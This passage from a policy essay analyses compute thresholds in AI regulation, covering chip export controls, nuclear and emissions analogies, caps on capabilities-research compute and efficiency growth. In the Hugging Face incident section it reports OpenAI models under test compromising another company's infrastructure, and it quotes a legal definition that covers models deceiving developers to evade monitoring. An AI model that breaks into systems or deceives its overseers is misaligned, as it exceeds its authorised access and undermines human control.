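If the only limit were 4,800, a manufacturer could avoid the rule by cutting the chip in half. Because of the density limit, it has to cut the chip into quarters, and the buyer has to connect twice as many pieces. The bureau could have prevented this too by removing the minimum of 1,600, but the rule would then have covered small, harmless chips made with the same technology.

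The H20 is a real case of dilution. Nvidia designed it for the Chinese market after the 2023 rule, with the same area of silicon as the H100 but only about 15 percent of its speed. It falls just below both the 2,400 limit on TPP and the 3.2 limit on density. Its fast memory still made it useful for running models, and in April 2025 the US government required a licence for it anyway. Unlike adding useless operations to a training run, this kind of dilution made the product worse at calculating, and it required Nvidia to use more silicon than the chip's speed needed.

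In November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security added a limit on a much larger total. Chinese companies could still rent computing power from data centres abroad, and the bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) describes the new rule as a way to stop them from using such rentals to circumvent the chip controls. The legal text, the bureau's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), applies to exports to overseas data centres that supply "significant" compute to companies headquartered in Macau or in countries under a US arms embargo, including China. It exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those of online shops.

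According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026), an exporter needs a licence if it knows that a data centre will supply such companies with more than 12,000,000 TPP, or about 760 H100s. The rule still uses the existing chip categories to define which chips it covers, so it combines limits on individual chips with a limit on data centres.

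The bureau also anticipated splitting at this level, so it adds up the compute of "linked data centers", which share resources and balance work as a unified whole. Two sites with 500 H100s each for Chinese customers exceed the limit only if they are linked. This rule is sensible for training, because it would be hard to train one large model on two sites that do not work together. It is less helpful against a customer running many copies of a finished model, since those copies can work separately.

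### Enrichment and the amount of uranium

Nuclear inspectors use a ratio and a total together. Enrichment is the percentage of uranium that is uranium-235, the form that sustains a chain reaction. Natural uranium contains 0.7 percent, fuel for most power plants 3 to 5 percent, and weapons-grade uranium about 90 percent. The International Atomic Energy Agency classes uranium as highly enriched at 20 percent or more. It counts 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium as a "significant quantity", roughly the amount at which it can no longer rule out a bomb. Below 20 percent, the significant quantity is 75 kilograms of uranium-235.

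A limit on enrichment alone would let a state stockpile low-enriched uranium, for which most of the enrichment work needed for a weapon is already done. By the standard formula for separation work, enriching natural uranium to 3.67 percent takes about 64 percent of the work needed to reach 90 percent, if the plant leaves 0.3 percent uranium-235 in its waste. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran, which is no longer in force, therefore limited both the enrichment level and the size of the stockpile. Iran could enrich uranium to at most 3.67 percent and keep at most 300 kilograms of it as uranium hexafluoride, which contains about 203 kilograms of uranium. Making one significant quantity at 90 percent would take about 740 kilograms of uranium enriched to 3.67 percent, so the permitted stock was little more than a quarter of the amount needed.

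Diluting uranium also makes it less dangerous. Mixing a kilogram of uranium enriched to 90 percent with 29 kilograms of natural uranium lowers the enrichment to 3.67 percent, and returning it to 90 percent would take more than a third of the original work. Adding useless operations to a model's training, however, leaves the model just as capable.

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) compares AI with nuclear technology for other reasons. Training the largest models takes expensive, visible infrastructure, and many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three companies, while export-controlled nuclear goods have between 6 and 59 manufacturers each. These features make it easier for inspectors to count compute. But although an inspector can measure uranium's enrichment from a sample to see how close it is to weapons grade, no similar measurement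 of a chip's operations reveals how dangerous the resulting model will be.

### Absolute caps and intensity targets for emissions

A ratio can fall while its numerator rises, if the denominator grows faster. In climate policy, an absolute cap limits tonnes of carbon dioxide, while an intensity target limits tonnes per unit of economic output. If intensity falls by 45 percent while output triples, total emissions rise by 65 percent.

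China's experience was close to this example. In 2009 its government promised to reduce emissions per unit of output by 40 to 45 percent between 2005 and 2020. By the official figures it exceeded the target, with a reduction of more than 48 percent, but the economy more than tripled in size, so total emissions still rose by more than two thirds.

The economists Denny Ellerman and Ian Sue Wing showed in *Absolute versus Intensity-Based Emission Caps* (2003) that an absolute cap and an intensity target can produce identical emissions if everyone knows how fast the economy will grow. The government sets the intensity target by dividing the desired total by expected output. But if output grows faster than expected, the intensity target allows more emissions, while the absolute cap becomes more expensive to meet. If output grows more slowly, the absolute cap may stop requiring any effort, but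 the intensity target still does.

A ratio can also encourage companies to enlarge the denominator. Stephen Holland, Jonathan Hughes and Christopher Knittel studied limits on carbon per unit of fuel energy in *Greenhouse Gas Reductions under Low Carbon Fuel Standards?* (2009). A fuel company can comply by selling less petrol or by selling more ethanol, which lowers its average. They proved that total emissions can therefore rise, although emissions fell under most of the assumptions in their simulation of the US market. A regulator who sets a ratio for AI companies should likewise expect them to cut activity that raises their average or add activity that lowers it.

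### The EU's one-third rule for modified models

Under the European Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model becomes the provider of the modified model if the modification uses more than a third of the compute that went into training the original. Its duties are then limited to the modification, for example documenting the data it added.

A ratio suits this purpose better than it would suit measuring danger, because the Commission wants to know how much of the model is the modifying company's work. But it can produce odd results when original models differ greatly in size. A company that adds 5 × 10^23 FLOP to a model trained with 10^24 has used half the original compute and becomes a provider. A company that adds 2 × 10^25 to a model trained with 10^26 has used only a fifth and does not become one, although it has used 40 times as much compute as the first company,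 on a far more capable model. A new model trained with 2 × 10^25 FLOP would exceed the EU's 10^25 threshold.

The compute used to modify a model is also a poor measure of how much the modification changes what the model can do. With a little fine-tuning, a company can greatly improve a particular skill, as in Erben and colleagues' mathematics example, or remove the model's safeguards, without becoming the model's provider.

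Several companies could also divide the work. Suppose three companies modify a model in turn, each using 30 percent as much compute as went into the version it received. The final model has taken 1.3 × 1.3 × 1.3 ≈ 2.2 times the original compute, yet no company has exceeded one-third of the compute behind the version it modified. The Commission could prevent this by adding up all modifications since the original release, but the last company might not know how much compute the others had used.

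If the modifier cannot find out or estimate the original model's training compute, the guidelines replace the ratio with a fixed total. For models with systemic risk, the category the 10^25 threshold applies to, the limit is a third of 10^25, or 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. For other general-purpose models, it is a third of 10^23 FLOP. This can be much stricter than the ratio. If the original was trained with 10^26 FLOP, a company that knows the figure can use ten times as much compute as one that doesn't before it becomes a provider. Modifiers therefore have a reason to obtain the figure, and developers of large models could help their customers by publishing it.

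### Capping the share of compute spent on capabilities

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes limiting the share of a company's compute that goes to making AI more capable. The aim is to slow AI progress while letting companies use the rest of their compute to serve customers or do safety research. In the paper's example, a company cuts that share from 66 percent to 20 percent.

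| Use of compute | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
| Capabilities research and development | 64% | 19% |
| Other research and development | 4% | 11% |
| Monitoring for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

The percentages are rounded. The capabilities totals of 66 and 20 percent also include the part of customer use that the company feeds back into training.

The accounting has four steps. The company first logs every job on its chips, with the type of chip, the hours it ran, the person or program responsible and the data involved. It then converts the hours to a common unit, such as hours on an H100, classifies each job, and estimates how much compute was idle. Next, it publishes the resulting shares, perhaps every two weeks. Finally, an outside auditor verifies them.

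Converting to a common unit prevents a simple form of dilution. Suppose a company has 15 new chips, each as fast as five old ones, and 85 old chips. If it uses the new chips for research and the old ones for customers, research takes 15 percent of the chip-hours but 47 percent of the computing power (75 of 160 units).

Deciding what belongs in the numerator is harder. Dean and Larsen count all work with any positive effect on capabilities, even if it also improves safety. In *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) note that the simplest robust definition would count everything an AI company does. That would leave no room for safety research or serving customers, so they propose exceptions, but they prefer to count doubtful cases as capabilities work. They think activities that use little compute are unimportant for this purpose.

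Dean and Larsen also want companies to publish descriptions of about 30 projects outside capabilities research, chosen at random in proportion to their compute. If 10 percent of that compute were really going to capabilities work, the sample would have a 96 percent chance (1 − 0.9^30) of including at least one capabilities project. If it were 2 percent, the chance would be 45 percent in one disclosure but almost 100 percent over a year of fortnightly disclosures. The auditor would still have to recognise the project from its description.

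Dean and Larsen think additional auditing could keep the error to about 6 percent, even if companies tried hard to cheat. That may be accurate enough to distinguish a company that uses 66 percent of its compute for research from one that uses 20 percent. But if the error is 6 percent of all the company's compute, a company reporting 15 percent could be using 21 percent, which is 40 percent more research compute than the cap allows.

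They are especially worried about mislabelled research and about work done on other companies' computers. A developer could pay a contractor to generate training data, which would split the total because the contractor's compute is counted in a separate account. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, an August 2026 forerunner of the proposal from the same group, would have companies agree not to buy AI-generated data or train on customers' data. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, argues that nearly every restriction on AI research, even one that does not mention compute, needs such verified accounts, because a company could otherwise move the forbidden work to chips that nobody monitors.

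### When the company's total grows

If capabilities research is capped at a fixed share of a company's compute, the compute allowed for it grows as fast as the company's total. Suppose a company has a million H100-equivalents and uses 66 percent of them, or 660,000, for capabilities research. A 15 percent cap reduces this to 150,000. Once the company has 4.4 million, 15 percent is 660,000 again. If its total doubled every year, it would reach 4.4 million in a little over two years, and if it tripled every year, in about 16 months.

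The company could also buy chips just to raise the limit. To use one more chip for capabilities under a 15 percent cap, it needs between five and six more for other purposes. Dean and Larsen's example includes idle chips in the total, so these extra chips could sit unused. Leaving that many idle would be very expensive, but customers would pay for chips used to serve them. As with ethanol, the rule rewards growth in the rest of the business.

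The cap still has an effect, because an uncapped company of the same size would do 4.4 times as much capabilities research. *How slower does takeoff go with 10 less compute* estimates that cutting research and development compute tenfold would slow AI progress about sixfold (plausible range 3.5 to 8) while AI is automating AI research. If the effect follows a power law, cutting compute by a factor of 4.4 would slow progress about threefold.

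Whether the slowdown lasts depends on how compute affects progress. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) models the growth rate of AI time horizons as proportional to the growth rate of compute. Holding research to a fixed share of the company's compute lowers research compute once, but it then grows as fast as the company's total. In such a model, progress would eventually return to its old rate from a lower starting point. The model assumes that better algorithms require more compute for experiments, which some researchers dispute.

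In a blog version of their proposal, Larsen and Dean (2026) roughly estimate that a 15 percent cap from January 2027 would delay by a year an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly speeds up its own development. They think this is probably not enough to prevent a catastrophe and want governments to use the year to prepare something more durable. The AI Futures Project had already pointed out that a constant percentage gains most of its extra time while models are still relatively weak. But the group thinks time is most valuable later, when the risks are greater and AI can help more with safety research.

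One response is to also require companies to use only models that are several months old for AI research. *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (elifland and romeo, 2026) rates this delay about as highly as a share cap, or slightly lower. It favours combining the two if politics allows, because the cap works immediately and the delay has more effect in the long term.

### Applying both limits

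Adding an absolute cap would deal with growth directly. Suppose the law limited capabilities research to at most 15 percent of a company's compute and at most 150,000 chips. A company with a million chips uses 300,000 of them for this research and wants to continue.

| What the company does | Chips per company | Used for capabilities | Share | 15% cap | 150,000-chip cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
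| Nothing | 1,000,000 | 300,000 | 30% | Violated | Violated |
| Splits into two companies | 500,000 | 150,000 | 30% | Violated | Met |
| Doubles its chips for other uses | 2,000,000 | 300,000 | 15% | Met | Violated |
| Does both | 1,000,000 | 150,000 | 15% | Met | Met |

In every row, 300,000 chips are working on capabilities. Two limits together stop a company that only splits its total or only dilutes its ratio, but not one that does both. To stop that, the regulator has to add up the compute of companies that are under common control or share their research, much as California does with revenue and the November 2026 export rule does with linked data centres. If the two halves are independent and keep their results secret from each other, the split makes them less efficient, because each has to make the same discoveries itself.

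Two limits close gaps only if exceeding either one triggers the rule. The 2022 chip rule covered only chips that exceeded both.

*How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary* proposes a hard cap on a company's total research compute, set as an absolute amount instead of a share, with a progressive tax below the cap. A separate limit on individual training runs would make evasion harder. None of these measures depends on how much compute the company uses for customers, so expanding that part of its business would not loosen the limits or lower the tax.

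The second limit is easy to calculate, since a company that knows its share also knows the number of chips. But the absolute number becomes harder to verify as the company grows. If the auditor's error is 6 percent of all compute, it amounts to 60,000 chips at a company with a million, and 264,000 at a company with 4.4 million, which is more than the whole allowance of 150,000.

More limits also tend to cover more things the regulator does not care about. The density limit would have covered many fast chips for games and other consumer uses, so the Bureau of Industry and Security exempted chips below 4,800 TPP that their makers neither design nor market for data centres. That exemption depends partly on how the manufacturer advertises the chip. A share cap would similarly cover small laboratories. A start-up with 100 chips and no customers might use 90 percent of them for capabilities research,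 so a 15 percent cap would stop most of its work without making anyone much safer. The cap would need a minimum size, like the 1,600 TPP in the chip controls, and companies could then try to split into pieces below it.

*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) presents an economic model in which a company can take extra compute for safety from either its customers or its capabilities research. Taking it from research delays new capabilities and the better services they would have brought customers. If full-speed development carries a 75 percent chance of catastrophe, an early increase in safety compute taken only from customers reduces the risk to 51 percent in the model. The best rule Gan tested that also cuts capabilities research lowers the risk by less than one additional percentage point.

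This suggests that a second restriction can add little when the first is well designed, though the probabilities depend on Gan's assumptions about how quickly safety research produces results. It also supports a different conclusion from Dean and Larsen's example, in which customers receive more compute and safety work grows using resources taken from capabilities research. If safety research takes a long time whatever its budget, slowing capabilities helps more than it does in Gan's model.

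## How rising efficiency changes what a fixed compute threshold covers

A compute threshold stays at the same number until someone amends the law, while developers keep finding ways to reach the same capability with fewer operations. Suppose efficiency grows by a factor g each year, where g is the efficiency multiplier of one year's methods measured against the previous year's. A capability that takes C₀ operations today will then take

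C(t) = C₀ / g^t

after t years. With g = 3, a capability that took 10^26 operations takes 10^26 / 27 ≈ 3.7 × 10^24 three years later. That is below the EU threshold of 10^25 as well as the states' 10^26. Conversely, a developer who stops just short of 10^26 operations after those three years gets a model that would originally have taken 2.7 × 10^27.

Developers also use more training compute every year, by a factor of about five according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the evidence by a large group of experts. A regulator that wants to keep covering the same capability therefore has to lower the threshold by a factor of g each year, while one that wants to keep covering only the largest training runs has to raise it fivefold. Starting from 10^26 with g = 3, the threshold after three years would be 3.7 × 10^24 for the first purpose and 1.25 × 10^28 for the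 second, which is more than 3,000 times higher.

Current laws mix the two purposes. The EU's presumption is about capabilities that match those of the most advanced models, so it moves with the frontier. California's law is about catastrophic risk, which it defines by deaths, injuries and damage. A model that could cause these does not become safer when a competitor releases a better one, but it may become safer for other reasons. For example, a model that can find flaws in widely used software does less harm once the software's owners have used similar models to find and fix them. A regulator who cares about a fixed level of danger might therefore lower the threshold more slowly than g suggests.

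### Estimates of annual efficiency growth

The figure of three comes from the 2024 study by Ho and colleagues. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) illustrates it with a model that took 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips to train in 2022. Two years later, an equally good model would take about 1,000. Computing power per dollar also improves by a factor of about 1.3 a year, so the price of training a model to a given capability falls by a factor of almost four each year. But g doesn't include cheaper chips, because they don't change the number of operations. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of two to six for g, but it too relies on a study from 2024.

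*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, from December 2025, found faster growth. It assumes that a model's capability score S rises with the logarithm of its training compute C:

S = k · ln C + b

where k measures how much a developer gains from more compute and b measures the quality of the developer's methods. The researchers estimated k by comparing models of different sizes within three generations of Meta's Llama models, since Meta used one method for each generation. The average was 0.168. Among the most capable models at each date, b rose by 0.297 a year. To get the same improvement from compute alone, a developer would have had to multiply compute by e^(0.297/0.168) ≈ 6, so g is about six.

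They also looked at the models with the highest b at each date, which were not always the most capable, and got a g of about nine. This second figure matters more for strong models that stay below a threshold, because the most efficient developers can build such models first.

Both figures are rough, mainly because k is hard to estimate. The first two Llama generations give g values of 5 and 4, while Llama 3.1 gives 20. With statistical error included, g could be anywhere from 1 (no improvement) to 50. The researchers distrust the Llama 3.1 result but saw no strong reason to exclude it. They did exclude distilled models, so a developer who also uses distillation could save more compute than these figures suggest.

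Experiments with small models give much lower estimates of efficiency gains. Gundlach and colleagues note that the 2024 estimate implies a 22,000-fold gain over ten years, or a factor of 2.7 a year, but that the gain could be as little as 20-fold at 10^16 operations, or a factor of 1.35 a year.

In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) used somewhat larger models. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took a published training method and a public collection of text, and trained models on different combinations of the two with up to 10^19 operations. They compared the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Over the six years, better text reduced the compute needed by a factor of 12.0, and better model design and training methods reduced it by a factor of 3.7. The two gains were mostly independent, so together they reduced the compute needed by a factor of about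 44, or 1.9 per year.

A threshold of 10^26 is ten million times larger than these runs, and Patel and Han give reasons why their results may not carry over. Better text may matter less for large models, which have the capacity to learn from poorer text. But many improvements in model design made large training runs possible, and a small experiment can't show that benefit. A regulator needs to know g near the threshold, where a single experiment costs tens of millions of dollars.

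| Estimate | g | Compute after three years for what took 10^26 | Years until 10^25 is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues, at 10^16 FLOP | 1.35 | 4.1 × 10^25 | 7.7 |
| Patel and Han, at 10^19 FLOP | 1.9 | 1.5 × 10^25 | 3.6 |
| Ho and colleagues | 3 | 3.7 × 10^24 | 2.1 |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, most capable models | 6 | 4.6 × 10^23 | 1.3 |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, most efficient models | 9 | 1.4 × 10^23 | 1.0 |

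A regulator choosing a value now could reasonably assume that g is between three and six at the scale of current thresholds. A threshold of 10^26 would then need to fall to 10^25 within about one to two years to keep covering the same capability.

Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, found that the cost of using a model to reach a given performance on five benchmarks has fallen even faster, by about 47 percent a quarter since 2023, or a factor of 13 a year. This cost depends partly on the price of chips and the size of the model. Training a smaller model for longer lowers it but may take more training compute. Putting 13 into the formula would therefore exaggerate how fast a threshold goes out of date.

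### OpenAI's record of pretraining loss

The most recent evidence is the loss record that OpenAI published in November 2026. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) proposed using perplexity, another way of expressing loss, to compare developers and inform shared safety standards. According to Cotra and Denain, the loss of OpenAI's models fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast.

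Over a short range, loss falls roughly in proportion to the logarithm of effective compute, so a slope 7.1 times steeper means that the yearly growth factor, g, is raised to the power of 7.1, not multiplied by seven. If OpenAI's effective compute had been growing by a factor of 1.5 a year, the new factor would be about 18 a year. If it had been growing by a factor of three, the new factor would be about 2,400.

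Effective compute also includes the actual compute, and OpenAI has not published how much it used for each model. The new models would be further above the thresholds than the old ones if most of the improvement came from larger runs, but they might have used no more compute than before if it came from better methods. The loss record is consistent with either explanation, so it shows that pretraining has sped up but is not enough to calculate g.

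The break in the trend may also exaggerate the change. In *gw's Shortform*, LessWrong commenter gw (2026) points out that OpenAI reportedly failed to scale up pretraining for two years. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, then described a model from about March 2026 as the result of two years of research coming together. On this account, improvements that would normally have been gradual arrived all at once, and OpenAI could also draw on computing power it had not yet used for pretraining. The commenter does not claim to know that this is true but thinks METR should have treated it as the default explanation.

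The record fits this account reasonably well. Mowshowitz observes that pretraining differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which were released almost three years apart. On METR's fitted slopes, loss fell by roughly 0.08 from 2022 to February 2026 and by another 0.12 in the following nine months. The total fall averages a little under 0.05 a year, about twice the earlier rate. Mowshowitz also reports the philosopher Toby Ord's concern that the curve's shape is an artefact of how OpenAI measured it. Mowshowitz doubts this but notes that OpenAI used only a small amount of text for the test.

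Even if efficiency is improving on average only twice as fast as before, sudden improvements are hard to account for in a law updated on a schedule. A regulator who had lowered a threshold by the same factor every year to match OpenAI's pretraining would have been too strict in 2025 and too lenient in late 2026.

Capability indices do not show the same break. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports METR's hypothesis that this is because models differ in how much they benefit from writing longer answers. A model with a much better loss may therefore not yet show its full advantage on the tests behind the indices. If METR is right, improvements in models below a threshold will show up in loss before they show up in test scores.

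Anthropic has probably sped up as well. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as in the past, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR guessed that perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration comes from AI itself. If efficiency has sped up as much as overall progress, a year's worth of gains now takes six months, and a g of 3 becomes 9. Outsiders can't check this well because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR's evaluators had found most informative, according to their *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

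### More ordinary models above the threshold

When the Biden administration chose a threshold of 10^26 operations in 2023, no model on the market had used that much. Epoch AI estimates that the first was Grok 3, which xAI released in February 2025. Extrapolating earlier trends, Epoch AI projected about 30 such models by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030, with the number nearly doubling each year.

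Large training runs are getting cheaper. Heim and Koessler's optimistic estimate for a run of 10^26 operations was $70 million in 2024. If computing power per dollar improves by a factor of 1.3 a year, the same run would cost about $41 million in 2026 and $15 million in 2030. By then, a company could train a model above the threshold without being near the frontier.

The projection covers only notable models that involved a new training run. Well below the frontier, such as at 10^23 operations, Epoch AI thinks the total number of published models could be four times higher than its projections. The counts are also partly guesses, because many developers do not disclose enough to calculate their compute. To find candidates above 10^25 operations, Epoch AI looked for models that scored at least as well as the weakest models known to have exceeded that amount, and then estimated their compute.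 This method can overstate how much compute an unusually efficient developer used.

The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, discussed both errors in an August 2026 article, *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*. The article says that covering too many models imposes a compliance tax on developers whose products pose no catastrophic risk, and that a rule meant for a handful of exceptional models becomes less targeted when it covers a couple of hundred.

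How much this matters depends on the duties the threshold triggers. In California, companies with annual revenue of $500 million or less have only the lighter reporting duties, so two hundred models from such companies would mostly mean more reports for officials to read, which is tolerable. The EU's extra duties for the most advanced models apply whatever the provider's revenue, and its threshold is a tenth of California's. But as the most advanced models improve, more providers will have good grounds to contest the EU's presumption that their models are among them.

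### Strong models below the threshold

In December 2026 Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that most of Anthropic's 2026 Claude models had used less than 10^26 operations, and that some of these were at the frontier. California's law does not treat a model below that threshold as a frontier model, however capable it is. As with a student model distilled from a larger one, the developer does not have to publish a transparency report for it, even if another of the developer's models is above the threshold. Anthropic publishes safety reports on its models anyway, but a competitor in the same position could legally choose not to.

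A statement that a model was trained with fewer than 10^26 operations leaves out details a regulator would need. It would be true of a model that took 9 × 10^25 operations and of one that took 10^25, but a threshold of 5 × 10^25 would cover only the first. It also leaves out whether the total includes the compute used to generate synthetic data and reinforcement learning attempts, which the state laws don't explicitly address. And if the model learned from a larger, unreleased one, its low total shows little about how much compute another developer would need to build a similar model from scratch.

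The statement also makes it harder to say how much compute the leading models use. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports that Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, puts them at about 10^27 operations. Both may be right, since one company's best model can use far more compute than another's. But if a Claude model trained with less than 10^26 operations performs as well as a rival trained with 10^27, Anthropic's methods are at least ten times as efficient by this count. A gap of that size between two companies in the same year is as large as two years of progress at g = 3, and adjusting the threshold each year would not remove it.

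### The Hugging Face incident

One incident in 2026 is probably not an example of a dangerous model below the compute threshold, although it looks like one. In July, OpenAI models that the company was testing compromised part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for other developers. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the state said the incident did not meet the reporting threshold of SB 53, California's law. "Threshold" here could refer to the models' training compute or to the incident's severity.

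The wording of the law points to seriousness. The California Legislature requires developers to report a "critical safety incident", which must be one of the following:

- Someone gains access to a frontier model's weights without permission, changes them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm. The law defines such a risk as one of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.
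- A developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- A frontier model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

A model's break-in to another company's servers is on this list only if someone is hurt, the damage is catastrophic, or the model deceives its developer in the way described. That definition is enough to explain the state's answer, however much compute the models had used. The compute threshold could also have excluded the incident, since every item on the list concerns frontier models, but lowering it to 10^25 without changing the definition would not have made the incident reportable.

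Bastians and Herbosch (2026) write in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the incident was reportable under the EU's AI Act, and OpenAI disclosed it to the European regulators. They warn that future incidents may not be reportable there. The EU has both a lower compute threshold and a different definition of a serious incident, so the comparison alone does not show which difference explains why the incident was reportable there.

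California's response also concentrates on incidents. In November 2026 the state published a review of its AI safety law. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) lists recommendations that include wider incident reporting, independent testing throughout a model's development, and powers to order an emergency shutdown and to cap the use of AI to design more powerful AI. None of the listed recommendations changes the 10^26 threshold, but one would have the state set baseline standards for all AI companies. If "all" includes companies whose models are below the threshold, the threshold would matter less, because it would no longer decide whether a developer has any safety duties.

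### Proposals for changing the number

With a single numerical threshold, lawmakers can reduce one error only by increasing the other, unless they add a second condition such as company size.

| Change to a threshold of 10^26 | Strong models below it | Ordinary models above it |
|---|---|---|
| No change | More each year | More each year |
| Lower it to 10^25 for every developer | Fewer | Many more |
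| Lower it to 10^25 for large developers only | Fewer | More, but only at large companies |
| Raise it in step with the largest training runs | Many more | Fewer |

Anthropic favours a threshold of 10^25 for large developers. Sacks objected on 30 November 2026 that this threshold would reach smaller companies and independent developers whose models are far less capable than the leading ones. He argued that well-funded laboratories could more easily afford to comply, so the rule could favour established companies such as Anthropic over smaller rivals.

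The objection is strong against a threshold of 10^25 that applies to every developer. At the prices used above, a run of that size costs about $4 million in 2026, which many start-ups can afford. The objection is much weaker against a rule that applies only to large developers, because a start-up could train any number of such models without being covered. The dispute is then about how to define a large developer. If the test is annual revenue, as in California, a new company with $2 billion from investors and no product yet would be exempt, even if its first model were among the best in the world. A test based on spending on compute, like the one in New York's original law, would cover it. Keeping the threshold at 10^26 exempts small developers but also leaves out frontier models of the kind McCandlish described.

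Anthropic's proposal would also go out of date. If g is three, a capability that took 10^26 operations in late 2023 takes less than 4 × 10^24 in late 2026, so a threshold of 10^25 is already too high to cover it. A threshold of 10^25 may be low enough to cover the models now at the frontier, but how long it stays low enough depends on how much more compute than that the most efficient of them used. The compute needed to match a frontier model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations would fall to 10^25 in two years at g = 3, and in a little over one year at g = 6.

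The EU's AI Act lets the European Commission amend the threshold without a new law, through a delegated act that takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council objects. The Act mentions better algorithms and more efficient hardware as developments that could justify an amendment. Better algorithms are a reason to lower the threshold, because strong models need fewer operations. More efficient hardware is a reason to raise it if the aim is to cover only the most advanced models, because more developers can afford to cross it. The Commission therefore has to decide whether it is worse to miss strong models or to cover less advanced ones.

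California has a weaker mechanism. Starting in January 2027, the state's Department of Technology must assess each year whether the definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer are still up to date, and recommend changes. Only the legislature can adopt those changes, so the review alone reduces neither error, and the direction of any change depends on the recommendation. A bill passed in 2027 would normally take effect in January 2028, and by then the compute needed for a given capability would have fallen by another factor of three to six.

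Earlier California bills would have allowed faster changes. The *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have let a state agency set new compute thresholds by regulation. An early version of SB 53 would have let the state's Attorney General update the definition of a large developer to keep up with the technology, according to an analysis for the California Assembly. The bill's supporters gave up this provision in September 2025 to meet opponents' objections, according to a later Assembly analysis. The same amendments removed the bill's quickest way to correct the compute threshold and made the threshold more important, because they excluded foundation models that do not meet it.

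Letting an agency change thresholds by regulation also has drawbacks. A developer planning a training run a year ahead would not know which rules will apply when the run finishes. Companies would also lobby the agency, and an agency that wanted to avoid conflict could raise the threshold as easily as lower it. These risks seem acceptable for a reporting duty.

Pachocki's proposal would avoid the need to estimate g. As Kaplan describes it, companies would agree on common limits based on loss and other measurements, and would not cross a limit until they were better at understanding and monitoring their models. A developer who reaches a given loss with fewer operations still reaches the limit, so the limit does not go out of date as efficiency improves. But Lorica reports two problems that Anthropic has raised with limits on pretraining. Companies would have a reason to get more out of reinforcement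 learning, which loss does not measure. They could also use the wait to find better training methods, which might let them improve their models faster than before once the limit was lifted.

The Center for Data Innovation wants Congress to have the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body, write a definition based on dangerous capabilities and update it regularly. If officials could measure those capabilities well, this would reduce both errors. But the Center for Data Innovation also wants the definition to keep covering only a relatively small number of models. These aims conflict as capabilities spread, because a model can remain dangerous after a hundred others have overtaken it. Suppose a model that took 10^26 operations and $41 million to train in 2026 could help someone make a biological weapon. If g is three and computing power per dollar keeps improving by a factor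 of 1.3 a year, another developer could train an equally capable model in 2029 for about $700,000. A definition that covered only the most capable models of the time would exclude the new model, although many more people could afford to build it.

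## Compute as the first filter, capability as the test

The right quantity for a threshold to measure depends on the harm legislators want to prevent. Some harms depend mainly on how capable a single model is. If a model can guide an amateur through making a biological weapon, one copy advising one person may be enough, and running a thousand copies does not improve the advice. Other harms grow with the number of copies. A model that writes one convincing scam message does little damage, but a criminal running a thousand copies can try to defraud a thousand times as many people.

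| Harm | What it depends on | Suitable quantity |
|---|---|---|
| Expert help with a weapon | What one model can do | Capability |
| Automated fraud | How many attempts the copies make | Compute used to run the model, or number of users |
| Cyberattacks on many targets at once | Both | Capability and compute used to run the model |
| AI speeding up AI research inside a company | Both | Capability and the company's research compute |

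*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025) recommends choosing a threshold that matches the purpose of the rule. Two of its examples from older laws show the same division between ratios and totals. US law limits lead in children's products to 100 parts per million in any accessible part, a ratio that suits a harm a single toy can cause. Under the Clean Air Act, some kinds of plant need a permit if they could emit 100 tons of a pollutant a year. This threshold is a total because the people living nearby breathe whatever the whole plant emits.

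### Harms that grow with use

Training compute doesn't measure how many copies of a model are running. Suppose a criminal uses a model with 100 billion parameters, and each scam conversation takes 5,000 tokens. At two operations per parameter per token, one conversation takes 10^15 FLOP, and a million conversations a day take 10^21 FLOP. About 40 H100s running at 30 percent of their rated speed could handle that load. With 400, the criminal could run ten million conversations a day, and the model's training compute would be the same.

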